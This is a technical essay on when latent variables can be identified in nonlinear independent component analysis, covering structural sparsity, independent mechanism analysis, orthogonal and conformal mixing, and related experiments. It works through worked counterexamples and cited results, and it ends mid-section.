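Sparse links can separate latents even if no observation depends on one latent alone. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, consider independent latents, no noise, and as many observations as latents. Let Fᵢ be the set of latents that affect observation i at some point, and let |F| be the total number of links. F̂ᵢ and |F̂| are the same quantities for the learned model. The theorem has four assumptions:

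1. The mixing function is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
2. For every observation i, row i of the Jacobian takes enough different values to span all vectors whose non-zero entries lie in Fᵢ. In addition, some fixed matrix T, with zeros in the same places as the matrix that relates the two models' Jacobians, turns each of these values into a vector whose non-zero entries lie in F̂ᵢ.
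3. The learned model has no more links than the true one, so |F̂| ≤ |F|.
4. For every latent k, there is a set of observations Cₖ such that the intersection of Fᵢ over all i in Cₖ is {k}. This is structural sparsity.

Under these assumptions, a model that fits the data perfectly recovers the latents up to relabelling and rescaling. The learner can try to meet the third assumption by choosing the sparsest model that fits. The fourth assumption is the graphical criterion of mechanism sparsity, with observations in place of later latents. Equivalently, for any two latents k and j, some observation depends on k but not on j. An anchor feature is the special case in which Cₖ has one member.

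Mixing normally adds links here too. The chain rule gives Ĵ = JT, where J and Ĵ are the true and learned Jacobians and T contains the derivatives of the true latents with respect to the learned ones. If an observation depends on the true latent k, and k is a mixture of two learned latents, the observation normally depends on both. As with mechanism sparsity, the learned model therefore contains a relabelled copy of the true links, and the third assumption rules out any others. If k also depended on the learned counterpart of another latent, j, every observation that depends on k would also have to depend on j, which contradicts structural sparsity.

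The weak point in this argument is that mixing does not always add links. If two true latents contain the same learned latent, its contributions to an observation can cancel.

### When counting zeros does not decide

For example, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be independent Gaussian latents with variance one, and let x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ + s₃ and x₃ = s₁ + s₃, so the mixing matrix A has rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). There is no anchor feature, but structural sparsity holds because only s₁ affects both x₁ and x₃, only s₂ affects both x₁ and x₂, and only s₃ affects both x₂ and x₃.

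The distribution of Gaussian data with mean zero depends only on its covariance matrix, which here is AAᵀ, with 2 in each diagonal entry and 1 everywhere else. Any matrix B with BBᵀ = AAᵀ therefore fits the data equally well. One such matrix comes from rotating the first two latents by 45 degrees, which gives u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Another is the Cholesky factor, the triangular matrix B that solves this equation. We can compute it for any covariance matrix, and the Darmois construction gives the same matrix for Gaussian data, apart from the scale of each latent.

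| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Links | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | s₁ + s₂ | s₂ + s₃ | s₁ + s₃ | 6 | 6.0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1.41u | 0.71u − 0.71v + s₃ | 0.71u + 0.71v + s₃ | 7 | 6.2 |
| Triangular | 1.41z₁ | 0.71z₁ + 1.22z₂ | 0.71z₁ + 0.41z₂ + 1.15z₃ | 6 | 5.6 |

The rotation adds a link, as the theory predicts. But the triangular model has six links, as many as the true model, even though its first latent z₁ is an equal mixture of s₁ and s₂. No model with fewer than six links fits, so choosing the sparsest model does not single out the true one. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights, a common substitute for counting links because gradient descent can handle it, would even favour the triangular model over the true one.

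We could try to break the tie by also requiring the learned model to satisfy structural sparsity. This rules out the triangular model, since every observation that depends on z₂ also depends on z₁. For this particular matrix, only the true model meets the requirement. But if we change a single weight, so that x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂, another model meets it too. The mixing matrix with rows (1.73, 1.41, 0), (0, 0.71, 1.22) and (1.15, 0, 0.82) gives the same covariances as the true one and has its zeros in the same places, but its first latent is 0.96s₁ − 0.19s₂ + 0.19s₃. A learner could therefore find the correct pattern of links and still have the wrong latents, although the mixing here is mild.

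### What the second assumption demands

The theorem would contradict this example without its second assumption. The first half of that assumption is a variability condition like those for mechanism sparsity. A linear mixing function violates this condition whenever an observation depends on more than one latent, because each row of the Jacobian is constant and spans only one dimension. Zheng and colleagues therefore state a separate result for linear mixing. The second assumption of that result in effect rules out cancellation by requiring any observation that depends on a true latent to also depend on every learned latent that contributes to that true latent.

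The triangular model violates this ban. In terms of its latents, s₁ = 0.71z₁ − 0.41z₂ + 0.58z₃ and s₂ = 0.71z₁ + 0.41z₂ − 0.58z₃. The z₂ and z₃ terms cancel in s₁ + s₂, so x₁ depends on z₁ alone.

The ban is hard to check because it concerns the relation between the true latents and the learned ones, and anyone who knew this relation would already know how to recover the true latents. Whether the ban holds also depends partly on the result of training, since one model learned from the data can satisfy it while another doesn't. In the three-variable example, the problem arises whatever the six weights are, because there is always a triangular model with no more than six links. Zheng and colleagues, however, describe the assumption as excluding a specific set of ill-posed parameters.

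With a nonlinear mixing function, the rows of the Jacobian vary and the first half of the assumption becomes reasonable. But the matrix that relates the two Jacobians now varies too, and it can cancel contributions at every point where no fixed matrix could. The second half excludes this by requiring that some fixed matrix make the same cancellations. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, argue that such a matrix almost always exists. It doesn't exist for the Darmois construction if the rows vary enough to satisfy the first half and x₁ depends on more than one latent. With three observations, the construction never needs more than six links, so the same tie occurs for every nonlinear model with the example's pattern.

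The tie is less of a problem in larger models with few links. With ten observations, a triangular model can have up to 55 links, while a true model with two latents per observation has only 20. The third assumption would then usually exclude the triangular model, although other models with cancellations might remain.

### Conditions on linear mixing

For linear mixing, several results avoid any condition on the learned model. Abrahamsen and Rigollet (2018), in *Sparse Gaussian ICA*, gave an algorithm that provably recovers a sparse mixing matrix with generic weights from the covariances alone, even if all the latents are Gaussian. They point out that the covariance matrix of r observations has r(r + 1)/2 distinct entries, which suggests that much denser matrices may also be recoverable. In the three-variable example, the covariance matrix has six distinct entries, exactly as many as there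 are unknown weights.

Zheng and colleagues also proved a theorem for linear mixing whose condition depends only on the true matrix and which allows more observations than latents. Roughly, any combination of latents must affect more observations than each of those latents does alone, even when their effects cancel as much as possible. The example fails this condition because subtracting the second column of A from the first cancels their shared entry and leaves (0, −1, 1), which has two non-zero entries, the same number as each column.

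In *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found a weaker condition, which is that for any two latents, at least two observations must depend on exactly one of them. They proved that recovery from covariances and sparsity is impossible without it. For instance, if x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂, only x₁ depends on exactly one latent. After a 45-degree rotation of the latents, x₂ depends on one latent and x₁ on both. There are three links either way, so sparsity can't distinguish the two versions.

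This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The proof also assumes that reordering the rows and columns can make the mixing matrix triangular, and that the covariances satisfy no equations by coincidence. The three-variable example meets the condition on pairs of latents, but no reordering makes its matrix triangular, because the links form a loop. Ng and colleagues use the same pattern, with the columns in a different order, as an example of what their theorem excludes.

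In tests on ten latents with weights between 0.2 and 0.8 in absolute value, the method recovered the latents much better than FastICA, a standard algorithm for linear ICA, at every sample size when all the latents were Gaussian. When some were exponential instead, the method's performance hardly changed, while FastICA's fell as the share of Gaussian latents rose.

### More observations and denser latents

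The 2022 theorem for nonlinear mixing requires equal numbers of latents and observations, which excludes most practical cases. Zheng and Zhang removed this restriction, so their result can cover a photograph with millions of pixels and only a dozen latents. Extra observations also make structural sparsity easier to satisfy, since each latent in a pair needs only one observation that depends on it and not on the other.

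The demonstration used random patterns in which each possible link was present with probability one half. With m observations, the chance that every observation of one latent also depends on a given other latent is (3/4)ᵐ. Ten latents form 90 ordered pairs, so we should expect about five such pairs with ten observations, 0.3 with 20 and fewer than 0.001 with 40. The method works because the latents affect different sets of observations, even though the patterns are not sparse in any ordinary sense, with half of all links present. Real links are not random, however. If brightness affects every pixel in a photograph, adding more pixels does not help.

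In the 2022 theorem, a single latent of this kind removes the guarantee for all the others. Zheng and Zhang recover the rest by reintroducing an auxiliary variable and dividing the latents into two groups. Latents in the first group are independent and satisfy structural sparsity among themselves. Those in the second may have dense links and depend on one another in any way, as the frequency and duration of smoking do, but their joint distribution must change with the auxiliary variable.

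If the second group has d latents, the theorem requires d + 1 sufficiently different values of the auxiliary variable to recover each latent in the first group separately and the second group as a block. With ten latents, three of them in the second group, four values are enough, compared with 21 for the earlier theorem that uses auxiliary variables alone. If the latents in the second group are independent of one another given the auxiliary variable, 2d + 1 values (seven in this case) also separate them individually. Sparsity reduces how much auxiliary information a learner needs, and removes the need for it only if every latent satisfies the criterion.

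### Tests with nonlinear mixing

Zheng and colleagues tested the 2022 theorem by training an invertible neural network to fit the data with a sparsity penalty. The average MCC was higher on data that satisfied structural sparsity than on data that did not. As the number of latents increased, the MCC stayed stable on data with structural sparsity and fell on data without it. However, the theorem concerns the mixing function, while the penalty they describe applies to the Jacobian of its inverse, which maps observations to latents. A sparse matrix can have a dense inverse. In the three-variable example, the inverse of A has nine non-zero entries and the inverse of the triangular matrix has six, so this penalty would favour the spurious solution.

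Zheng and Zhang penalised the Jacobian of the mixing function instead. They used twice as many observations as latents and ran 20 random seeds. Again, the MCC was higher for data that satisfied the assumptions, both when all the latents had sparse links and when half of them relied on an auxiliary variable.

Both teams also trained models on drawings of triangles that vary in rotation, width, height and grey level. Changing one learned latent at a time seemed to change the drawings in only one of these respects. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that the conditions may hold in practice. But structural sparsity seems to fail for these drawings, because width affects only pixels that the edge of some triangle can cross, and grey level affects all of those pixels too. If the models did recover the four factors, something other than the theorem must explain why.

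### Finding the links by clique search

The theorems for nonlinear mixing without anchors assume that the number of latents is known. Kim and Zhou (2026), in *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search*, estimate this number together with the links and allow the latents to depend on one another. They again rely on anchor features, but need only one per latent.

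Their method builds a graph in which two observations are connected if they share a latent. Suppose a questionnaire has two items about anxiety, two about mood, and one that depends on both. The anxiety items and the shared item are all connected to one another, as are the mood items and the shared item. Such a group is called a clique, and it is maximal if no other observation can join it. Kim and Zhou prove that if every latent has an anchor feature, each latent corresponds to exactly one maximal clique containing an observation that belongs to no other maximal clique. The questionnaire has two such cliques, so it has two latents. In the three-variable example above, every pair of observations shares a latent, so the graph is a single triangle and the method would find one latent instead of three.

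In practice, the method has to infer the links from the strength of dependence between observations. This works if every pair that shares a latent is more strongly dependent than every pair that doesn't. Correlation between latents makes this harder, because observations with different latents are then dependent too. The method tries many thresholds for dependence strength, fits a neural network with the links that each threshold implies, and chooses the model that best predicts held-out data.

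Kim and Zhou tested this on three or four correlated latents, each with five observations of its own. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 samples for each of three arrangements of the latents. The F₁ score for the links, which is 1 if the model finds every link and no false ones, averaged between 0.95 and 0.96. The estimated number of latents averaged 3.1 when there were three, and 4.2 or 4.3 when there were four.

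In larger simulations, with up to 1,500 observations and 100 latents, the method recovered the links almost perfectly even when the latents had correlations of 0.75. Missing anchors affected recovery more. When 20 per cent of the latents had no anchor, the F₁ score fell to about 0.9 and the method found about 80 per cent of the latents. When 40 per cent had none, the F₁ score was 0.75 and the method found 60 per cent. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true links to choose the best threshold. The theorem guarantees recovery of only the links and the number of latents. Recovering the latents' values depends on the neural network that the method fits afterwards.

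### Recovery without a decoder

All the methods so far learn a decoder, or at least a model of how latents produce observations. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) applies structural sparsity to an encoder without a decoder. The encoder is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that learns by matching its representation of one observation to its representation of the next. Earlier in 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that one such method, LeJEPA, recovers the latents up to a rotation. Their theorem assumes that the latents are independent standard Gaussians that all change over time at the same rate.

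DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularisation) looks for the rotation of the representation that gives the fewest links. Around many sample points, it uses linear regression to estimate how the observations respond to small changes in the representation. It then rotates the representation to minimise the sum of the absolute responses. The encoder stays fixed, so the method can use a pretrained encoder.

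The theorem requires only that no two latents affect exactly the same set of observations and that no fixed combination of an observation's derivatives with respect to its latents is zero everywhere. Unlike the second assumption of the 2022 theorem, the derivative condition concerns only the true model. This is enough because the remaining ambiguity is a fixed rotation, which can't vary from point to point to make the derivatives cancel. Linear mixing violates the condition whenever an observation depends on two latents, because both derivatives are then constant, so the theorem doesn't cover the three-variable example either.

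Starting from a rotation also explains why sparsity can single out the latents even when one affects all the observations that another does. Suppose illumination affects every pixel and an object's colour affects only some. Mixing colour into the learned latent for illumination adds no links, but a rotation that does this must also mix some illumination into another learned latent, which then gains links.

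Zheng, Klindt and colleagues prove that their condition on the pattern of links is weaker than those of the 2022 and 2024 theorems. The comparison doesn't extend to the theorems as a whole, because DSReg also relies on Gaussian latents and on pairs of successive observations, while the 2022 theorem uses neither. For linear mixing, Ng and colleagues had already shown that distinct sets of observations are not enough to single out the latents.

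The experiments match the theory closely. In one set of simulations, the first latent affected every observation, the second affected all but the first observation, and so on. LeJEPA's representations still mixed the latents, while DSReg recovered them almost perfectly at every size tested. DSReg also succeeded when two latents affected the same observations except for one. When two latents affected exactly the same observations, it recovered them as a pair but could not separate them, as the theory predicts.

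The researchers also trained encoders on rendered images. DSReg recovered the latents as well as a rotation fitted to the true latents did. In a test with eight latents, their recovery scores stayed within 0.001 of each other as the representation grew to 32 dimensions. On dSprites, a standard dataset of simple shapes, the encoder only partly completed the first step, recovering the latents up to a rotation, and this limited the final result. All the images were synthetic, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on a physical robot, where the latents may be non-Gaussian and change at different speeds.

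## Is it enough that each latent variable acts on the observations in its own direction?

Assuming sparse links can't separate latents that all affect the same observations, as when both microphones in a room pick up both voices. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) may still separate them. It assumes that the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal, so small changes in different latents move the observations in perpendicular directions. For example, if x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂, raising s₁ moves the observations in the direction (1, 1), and raising s₂ moves them in the perpendicular direction (1, −1).

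### From independent mechanisms to perpendicular directions

The idea comes from the principle of independent causal mechanisms. An established test of this principle compares a cause with the mechanism that produces its effect, but this test fails when the cause is latent.

Gresele and colleagues found a similar weakness in a linear test called the trace method. The test applies when the effects are Ac, where c is a vector of causes with covariance matrix Σ. If A arose without regard to Σ, the average variance of the effects should roughly equal the average variance of the causes times the average squared length of A's rows. When we observe the causes, this equation can fail, for instance if A is tuned to cancel the correlations between them. When the causes are latent, we can always replace them with uncorrelated latents of variance one and change A to match. The equation then holds for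 every A, so the test can't reject any model.

Gresele and colleagues therefore compared the latents' influences with one another. In the room with the microphones, each speaker's influence on the recordings depends on where that speaker stands, and people usually don't choose their places to create a particular relation between these influences.

The step from this idea to orthogonality relies on the fact that two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.7 for two microphones but only 0.01 for a photograph with 10,000 pixels. IMA goes further and requires the directions to be exactly perpendicular at every point. The argument for this requirement is weak when n is small and stronger when n is large, provided that the directions are unrelated.

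The columns can be related even when nobody intends it. Suppose a photograph shows a long, thin rod that leans like a forward slash. Moving the rod right changes nearly the same pixels in nearly the same way as moving it down, so the columns for its horizontal and vertical position are almost parallel. Deliberate design can also make columns more alike. Gresele and colleagues give the example of a concert hall whose acoustics make the performers sound much the same from every seat.

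### The IMA contrast

The IMA contrast measures how far the columns are from orthogonal. At a single point s, it is

c(s) = Σᵢ ln‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − ln|det J(s)|,

where ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ is the length of column i and J(s) is the Jacobian. The contrast of a whole model is the average of c(s) over the distribution of the latents.

In the formula, the absolute value of the determinant is the volume of a slanted box whose edges are the columns, and the product of the lengths is the volume of an upright box with edges of the same lengths. Slanting a box reduces its volume, so the contrast is never negative, and it is zero only if all the columns are perpendicular. For two columns at an angle φ, it equals −ln(sin φ).

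| Mixing function | First column | Second column | Determinant | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar coordinates: x₁ = r cos θ, x₂ = r sin θ | (cos θ, sin θ), length 1 | (−r sin θ, r cos θ), length r | r | ln 1 + ln r − ln r = 0 |
| Shear: x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ | (1, 0), length 1 | (1, 1), length √2 | 1 | ln 1 + ln √2 − ln 1 ≈ 0.35 |

Polar coordinates are an example of an orthogonal mixing function that is strongly nonlinear. The shear is linear but has a positive contrast, because its columns are 45 degrees apart instead of 90.

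Relabelling the latents only reorders the columns. Rescaling a latent, even by a different amount at each of its values, multiplies the length of its column and the determinant by the same factor, which cancels. The contrast is therefore unaffected by exactly the ambiguities that no method can remove. Gresele and colleagues point out that a similar measure based on the rows of the Jacobian would not have this property.

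Rescaling an observation, however, can change the contrast. If we double the volume of the second microphone in the opening example, the columns become (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the contrast rises from 0 to 0.22. Whether a model satisfies IMA can therefore depend on the units of measurement.

IMA's requirement that the columns be orthogonal hardly matters for linear mixing. We can first whiten the data, which means transforming it linearly so that the observations are uncorrelated and have variance one. If the latents are independent, the columns of the new mixing matrix are then orthogonal, even if the original columns weren't. But when the mixing is nonlinear, the Jacobian varies from point to point, and a single linear transformation of the data generally can't make its columns orthogonal everywhere, so IMA is a real restriction.

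### Why known spurious solutions violate the assumption

The Darmois construction produces a decoder with a triangular Jacobian. With two observations, the Jacobian's columns are (a, b) and (0, c), with c nonzero, so they are perpendicular only if b is zero. If b is zero everywhere, x₁ depends only on the first latent and x₂ only on the second. Since the construction makes these latents independent, x₁ and x₂ are also independent. Gresele and colleagues extended this argument to any number of observations and proved that a Darmois solution has a positive contrast whenever at least two observations are dependent.

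We can check this on the earlier example, where s₁ and s₂ are exponential and the observations are their sum and difference. The true model has a contrast of zero. In the Darmois solution, one latent depends only on the sum t = s₁ + s₂, and the other is s₁'s share of that sum, p = s₁/(s₁ + s₂). We can use t itself as the first latent without changing the contrast. The decoder is then x₁ = t and x₂ = t(2p − 1), and its Jacobian has columns (1, 2p − 1) and (0, 2t). Its contrast is ½ ln(1 + (2p − 1)²), which is zero only when p = ½ and averages 0.13. Minimising the contrast would therefore select the true model over the Darmois solution.

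The rotated-Gaussian transformation usually violates orthogonality as well. Converting latents to a Gaussian scale stretches each axis by an amount that varies from point to point. Where the axes are stretched unequally, the rotated latents no longer move the observations in perpendicular directions. Suppose the observations are the two uniform latents themselves, and we apply the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example. The directions in which the new latents move the observations are perpendicular at the point (0.5, 0.5) but more than 130 degrees apart at (0.9, 0.5).

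Gresele and colleagues proved that this transformation produces a positive contrast under two conditions. The true mixing function must be conformal, meaning that at each point the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal and equal in length, so it preserves angles. The rotation must also mix at least one non-Gaussian latent with another latent. If all the latents are Gaussian, the contrast stays at zero.

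These theorems exclude two families of spurious solutions but leave open whether others satisfy IMA. Gresele and colleagues did not claim full identifiability.

### The first experiments

They tested the theory with normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks that can calculate the data's probability density exactly. The true mixing functions were random Möbius transformations, which are conformal and combine shifts, rotations, rescaling and inversions. An inversion divides a point by its squared distance from the origin, which swaps the inside and outside of a sphere.

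They trained flows with triangular Jacobians to learn the Darmois solution for each of 1,000 random mixing functions with two latents. Every learned solution had a contrast clearly above zero. They repeated this with 50 mixing functions for each of two, three, five and ten latents, and the contrast generally increased with the number of latents.

They then trained flows without the triangular restriction to maximise the log-likelihood of the data minus λ times the contrast. They used five or seven latents and set λ to 0, 0.5 or 1, with 50 models for each combination. Most of the models fitted the data well for every value of λ. The penalty improved the MCC by about the same amount whether λ was 0.5 or 1. It also improved a second score that compares the true and learned Jacobians and is zero only if the model recovers the latents up to relabelling and rescaling. The contrast can therefore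 guide learning, but all of these mixing functions were conformal, and most orthogonal functions are not conformal.

### Conformal maps

Buchholz and colleagues proved in 2022 that conformal (angle-preserving) mixing functions are identifiable. If two models with mixing functions f and g fit the same data, applying g and then the inverse of f maps one set of latents to the other. When f and g both preserve angles, so does this map. By Liouville's theorem, every such map in three or more dimensions is a Möbius transformation.

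This leaves very few candidates. Inversions can't turn one set of independent latents into another, and neither can rotations if at most one latent is Gaussian, for the same reason as in linear ICA. The remaining ambiguities are the order of the latents, their signs, a constant shift and a common scale. The theorem also requires a mild smoothness condition on the latents' densities.

In two dimensions, conformal maps are much more varied. One can map a square onto the inside of a circle, for example. Buchholz and colleagues still proved identifiability when each latent lies in a bounded interval and its density stays between two positive bounds.

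### Orthogonal maps that are not conformal

The argument for conformal maps fails when the columns have different lengths. The Jacobian of the map between the two sets of latents then scales each axis separately, applies a rotation or reflection, and scales each axis separately again. The map need not preserve angles, so Liouville's theorem does not apply.

There are also far more orthogonal maps than conformal ones. For example, with six latents, we could apply a different two-dimensional conformal map to each of three pairs, and then a Möbius transformation to all six. The resulting map is orthogonal but usually not conformal.

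Buchholz and colleagues proved a weaker property for this class, which they call local identifiability. Suppose the mixing function changes smoothly over time while remaining orthogonal, and we know what it is at the start and how it behaves near the edges of the latents' range at all times. Then the distribution of the observations determines the mixing function at every later time.

Unrestricted nonlinear functions don't have this property. If two latents are uniform on a square, we can draw a circle inside it and rotate only the points inside the circle about its center, by an angle that varies with radius and falls smoothly to zero at the edge. The latents remain uniform, and scaling the angles up or down gives a continuous range of spurious solutions. The theorem shows that no such range exists if every function in it must be orthogonal.

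The theorem doesn't rule out spurious solutions that can't be reached by gradual change from the true one, or that differ from it at the edges. Buchholz and colleagues conjectured that typical orthogonal models are fully identifiable, but there are certainly some exceptions.

### The Gaussian counterexample

Suppose the observations x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. One explanation is that the latents are x₁ and x₂ themselves. The mixing function is then the identity, whose contrast is zero.

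The latents could also be the radius r and the angle θ of the point (x₁, x₂). The joint density of x₁ and x₂ is e^(−r²/2)/(2π). Changing to polar coordinates multiplies it by r, so the joint density of r and θ is r e^(−r²/2) times 1/(2π). The first factor depends only on r and the second is constant, so r and θ are independent. Their mixing function also has a contrast of zero.

Both models have independent latents and orthogonal mixing functions, and both fit the data perfectly, but the radius r depends on both x₁ and x₂. Forbidding Gaussian latents doesn't solve the problem, because neither r nor the angle θ is Gaussian. A learner could still return x₁ and x₂ when the true latents are r and θ, or the reverse. This doesn't contradict the theorem about Darmois solutions, which requires dependent observations.

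The problem extends beyond Gaussians. Buchholz and colleagues proved that every smooth distribution that is unchanged by rotation can be explained by independent latent variables that are polar coordinates. In three dimensions, we can choose any direction as the north pole, and each choice gives a different latitude and longitude that fit the data equally well.

They did not consider this a general obstacle, because few real data sets are perfectly symmetric. Polar coordinates also break down at the centre, where every angle gives the same point. This suggests that a full theorem needs conditions on what happens at the ends of the latents' ranges.

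### Full support in place of independence

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves two theorems on full identifiability for orthogonal mixing functions. Both require the functions to be real-analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point. One theorem assumes independent latents, of which at most one is Gaussian. The other allows dependent latents but requires full support.

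Full support means that the latents are bounded and that every combination of their values can occur, but they can still be strongly dependent. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, yet a room on a high mountain can be heated.

This condition can help us choose between coordinate systems. If a ball can be anywhere on a rectangular field, its horizontal and vertical positions have full support, because every combination of them can occur. Polar coordinates don't, because the ball can be further from the centre toward a corner than toward a side. On the bend of a running track, radius and angle have full support, but horizontal and vertical position don't.

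For conformal mixing with three or more latents, the latents' range doesn't have to be a box. Simon and colleagues proved that knowing the shape of the range is enough to recover the latents up to the symmetries of that shape, provided no inversion maps the shape onto itself. Most shapes meet this condition, though a ball does not. Simon and colleagues needed another condition for general orthogonal functions.

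### The joint-variation condition

The extra condition restricts how the directions of the columns can differ between two models that fit the same data. At each point, we divide every column by its length, and a rotation or reflection R relates the resulting directions in one model to those in the other. If all the derivatives of R with respect to each single latent are zero at some point, the condition requires all its mixed derivatives to be zero there too. In other words, if R stays the same when we vary the latents one at a time from that point, it must also stay the same when we vary several together.

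The proof combines the conditions in three steps:

1. Orthogonality implies that the map between the two sets of latents only stretches the axes, applies R, and stretches the axes again.
2. Full support implies that, after rescaling, this map takes a box onto itself. It must take faces to faces and edges to edges, so along each edge R can only relabel the latents or reverse their direction. It can't change gradually from one relabelling to another, so it is constant along the edge.
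3. At a corner, changing any single latent means moving along an edge, so all the derivatives of R with respect to single latents are zero. By the joint-variation condition, the mixed derivatives are zero too. Since R is analytic, it is then constant throughout the box, and each learned latent is a function of exactly one true latent.

Orthogonality and full support therefore fix R only at the edges of the box, and the joint-variation condition extends the result to the interior. The following example shows that we can't simply drop the joint-variation condition.

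Let x and y be the coordinates of a ball on a unit square table, and let v = y + 0.05 sin(πy) cos(2πx). The curves on which v is constant run from the left side to the right side and meet both at right angles. The bottom and top edges are two of these curves. A second family of curves runs from bottom to top and crosses the first at right angles. We can label each curve in the second family by the point u where it starts on the bottom edge.

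The result is a slightly wavy grid that is analytic and orthogonal, and every combination of u and v between 0 and 1 occurs. But u and v each depend on both x and y, and at the point (0.25, 0.5) the wavy grid is tilted by 17 degrees relative to the straight one. If the ball can be anywhere on the table, (x, y) and (u, v) both have full support and fit the data perfectly. Replacing 0.05 with another small number gives another grid, so there are infinitely many spurious solutions.

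The joint-variation condition excludes this pair of models, because the tilt is zero along all four edges but not in the interior. Simon and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that an effect that appears only when several latents vary together would belong to none of them. The data can't support or refute this argument, since both grids fit equally well. Like the ban on cancellation in the 2022 theorem about sparse links, the condition concerns the relation between the true model and the learned one.

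Assuming independent latents would rule out the wavy grid in some cases. For example, if x and y are independent and uniform, u and v are dependent. But the 2026 theorem for independent latents also assumes the joint-variation condition, so it does not prove the conjecture by Buchholz and colleagues. The theorem's proof uses independence, and the assumption that at most one latent is Gaussian, to remove a fixed rotation that the other conditions may leave.

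That theorem also restricts the mixing function at the ends of each latent's range, where the other latents must still affect the observations and the observations must stay finite. This excludes both explanations in the Gaussian counterexample, because the angle has no effect when the radius is zero, and x₁ and x₂ are unbounded. It also excludes linear mixtures of exponential latents, which linear ICA can recover.

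### Training 720 flows

Simon and colleagues tested their theorems by training 720 normalising flows. They used three, six or nine latents, either independent or dependent, and mixing functions that were either conformal or more generally orthogonal. For each combination they trained 30 flows with the IMA contrast as a penalty and 30 without it. Each data set had 10,000 points.

To create dependent latents with full support, they passed random noise through an untrained flow and typically replaced a quarter of the resulting distribution with a uniform one. They built the more general mixing functions from polar, elliptic and parabolic coordinates, surfaces of revolution, and Möbius transformations.

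All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but only those with the penalty tended to recover the latents. For six independent latents, the average MCC was 0.71 without the penalty and 0.96 with it. Results for dependent latents were similar.

Recovery was worse with nine latents. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to training getting stuck on solutions in which the range of the learned latents folds over itself. Such a model can have a high likelihood and nearly orthogonal columns without meeting the full-support condition. They therefore added another penalty, on points near the edge of the range that the flow sends outside it. The penalty requires some prior knowledge of the range, although training sometimes succeeds without it.

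These results are strong evidence that the contrast helps, but the theorem doesn't fully explain them. The training objective doesn't enforce the joint-variation condition. Conformal functions preserve right angles, so combining one with the wavy grid gives another orthogonal function. The tests with conformal mixing and dependent latents therefore had infinitely many spurious solutions with zero contrast and full support. The flows may have avoided them because neural networks tend to learn simpler functions, or because the learned latent distribution wasn't flexible enough to fit them.

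### More observations than latents

A photograph has far more pixels than latents, so the Jacobian J of the map from latents to pixels is not square and has no determinant. Its columns can still be orthogonal, and we can replace |det J| in the contrast with the square root of det(JᵀJ), which is the volume of the slanted box that the columns span in pixel space.

The identifiability theorems carry over because they rely on the map between two sets of latents, which have the same dimension however many observations there are. Buchholz and colleagues assume for simplicity that we know the surface the observations lie on, though under mild conditions we can learn it from the data. The extra dimensions also make conformal functions much more flexible. For example, we can roll a flat sheet of paper into part of a cylinder without changing any angle on it, which no Möbius transformation of the plane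 can do.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. The penalty requires the full Jacobian at every training step, and Gresele and colleagues report that the computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Simon and colleagues say the direct approach takes too much computation for images and that finding an efficient substitute is an open problem.

### Why variational autoencoders favour orthogonality

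Variational autoencoders can favour orthogonal Jacobian columns without computing the Jacobian. For each image, the encoder returns a distribution over latent values, usually a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix. Such a Gaussian can represent uncertainty about each latent separately, but not correlations between latents.

Suppose two latents change an image in nearly the same way. Raising one and lowering the other then leaves the image almost unchanged, so their plausible values are correlated. The encoder can't represent this correlation, which lowers the training objective. If the latents change the image in perpendicular directions, there is no such correlation to lower the objective.

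If the noise in the images is small, with variance σ², the correct distribution of the latents given the image is approximately Gaussian, with inverse covariance matrix JᵀJ/σ². The loss from using the best diagonal Gaussian instead is ½(Σᵢ ln (JᵀJ)ᵢᵢ − ln det(JᵀJ)), which does not depend on σ. The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the squared lengths of the columns of J, so the loss equals the IMA contrast. For the shear in the table above, it is again 0.35. Simon and colleagues credit Reizinger and colleagues (2022) and Allen (2024) with the formal proofs that these autoencoders favour orthogonality.

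This preference doesn't always determine the latents. If the columns are orthogonal and have equal lengths, rotating the latents keeps the columns orthogonal. These models assume standard Gaussian latents, so the objective has the same value for the rotated latents as for the original ones.

Simon and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the pressure towards orthogonality. They trained a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on the term that pulls the latents towards independent Gaussians. They then replaced the diagonal Gaussian in the encoder with a normalising flow, which can represent correlations, and kept the rest of the model the same. If independence alone separated the latents, the more flexible encoder should separate them at least as well.

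It did worse on both image data sets, according to all five measures. One of these, the DCI disentanglement score, is highest when each learned latent helps to predict only one true factor. Averaged over ten random seeds, this score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The flow may also have changed training in other ways, so orthogonality may not account for the whole difference. The ordinary model's results on 3DShapes also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across seeds, so the preference for orthogonal columns does not reliably separate the latents.

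## Do the three assumptions pick out the same latent variables?

The three assumptions can select different latents from the same data. Suppose two observations are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. One explanation is the shear from the discussion of IMA, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating s₁ and s₂ by any angle gives another linear model that fits the data perfectly. Four of these models matter here:

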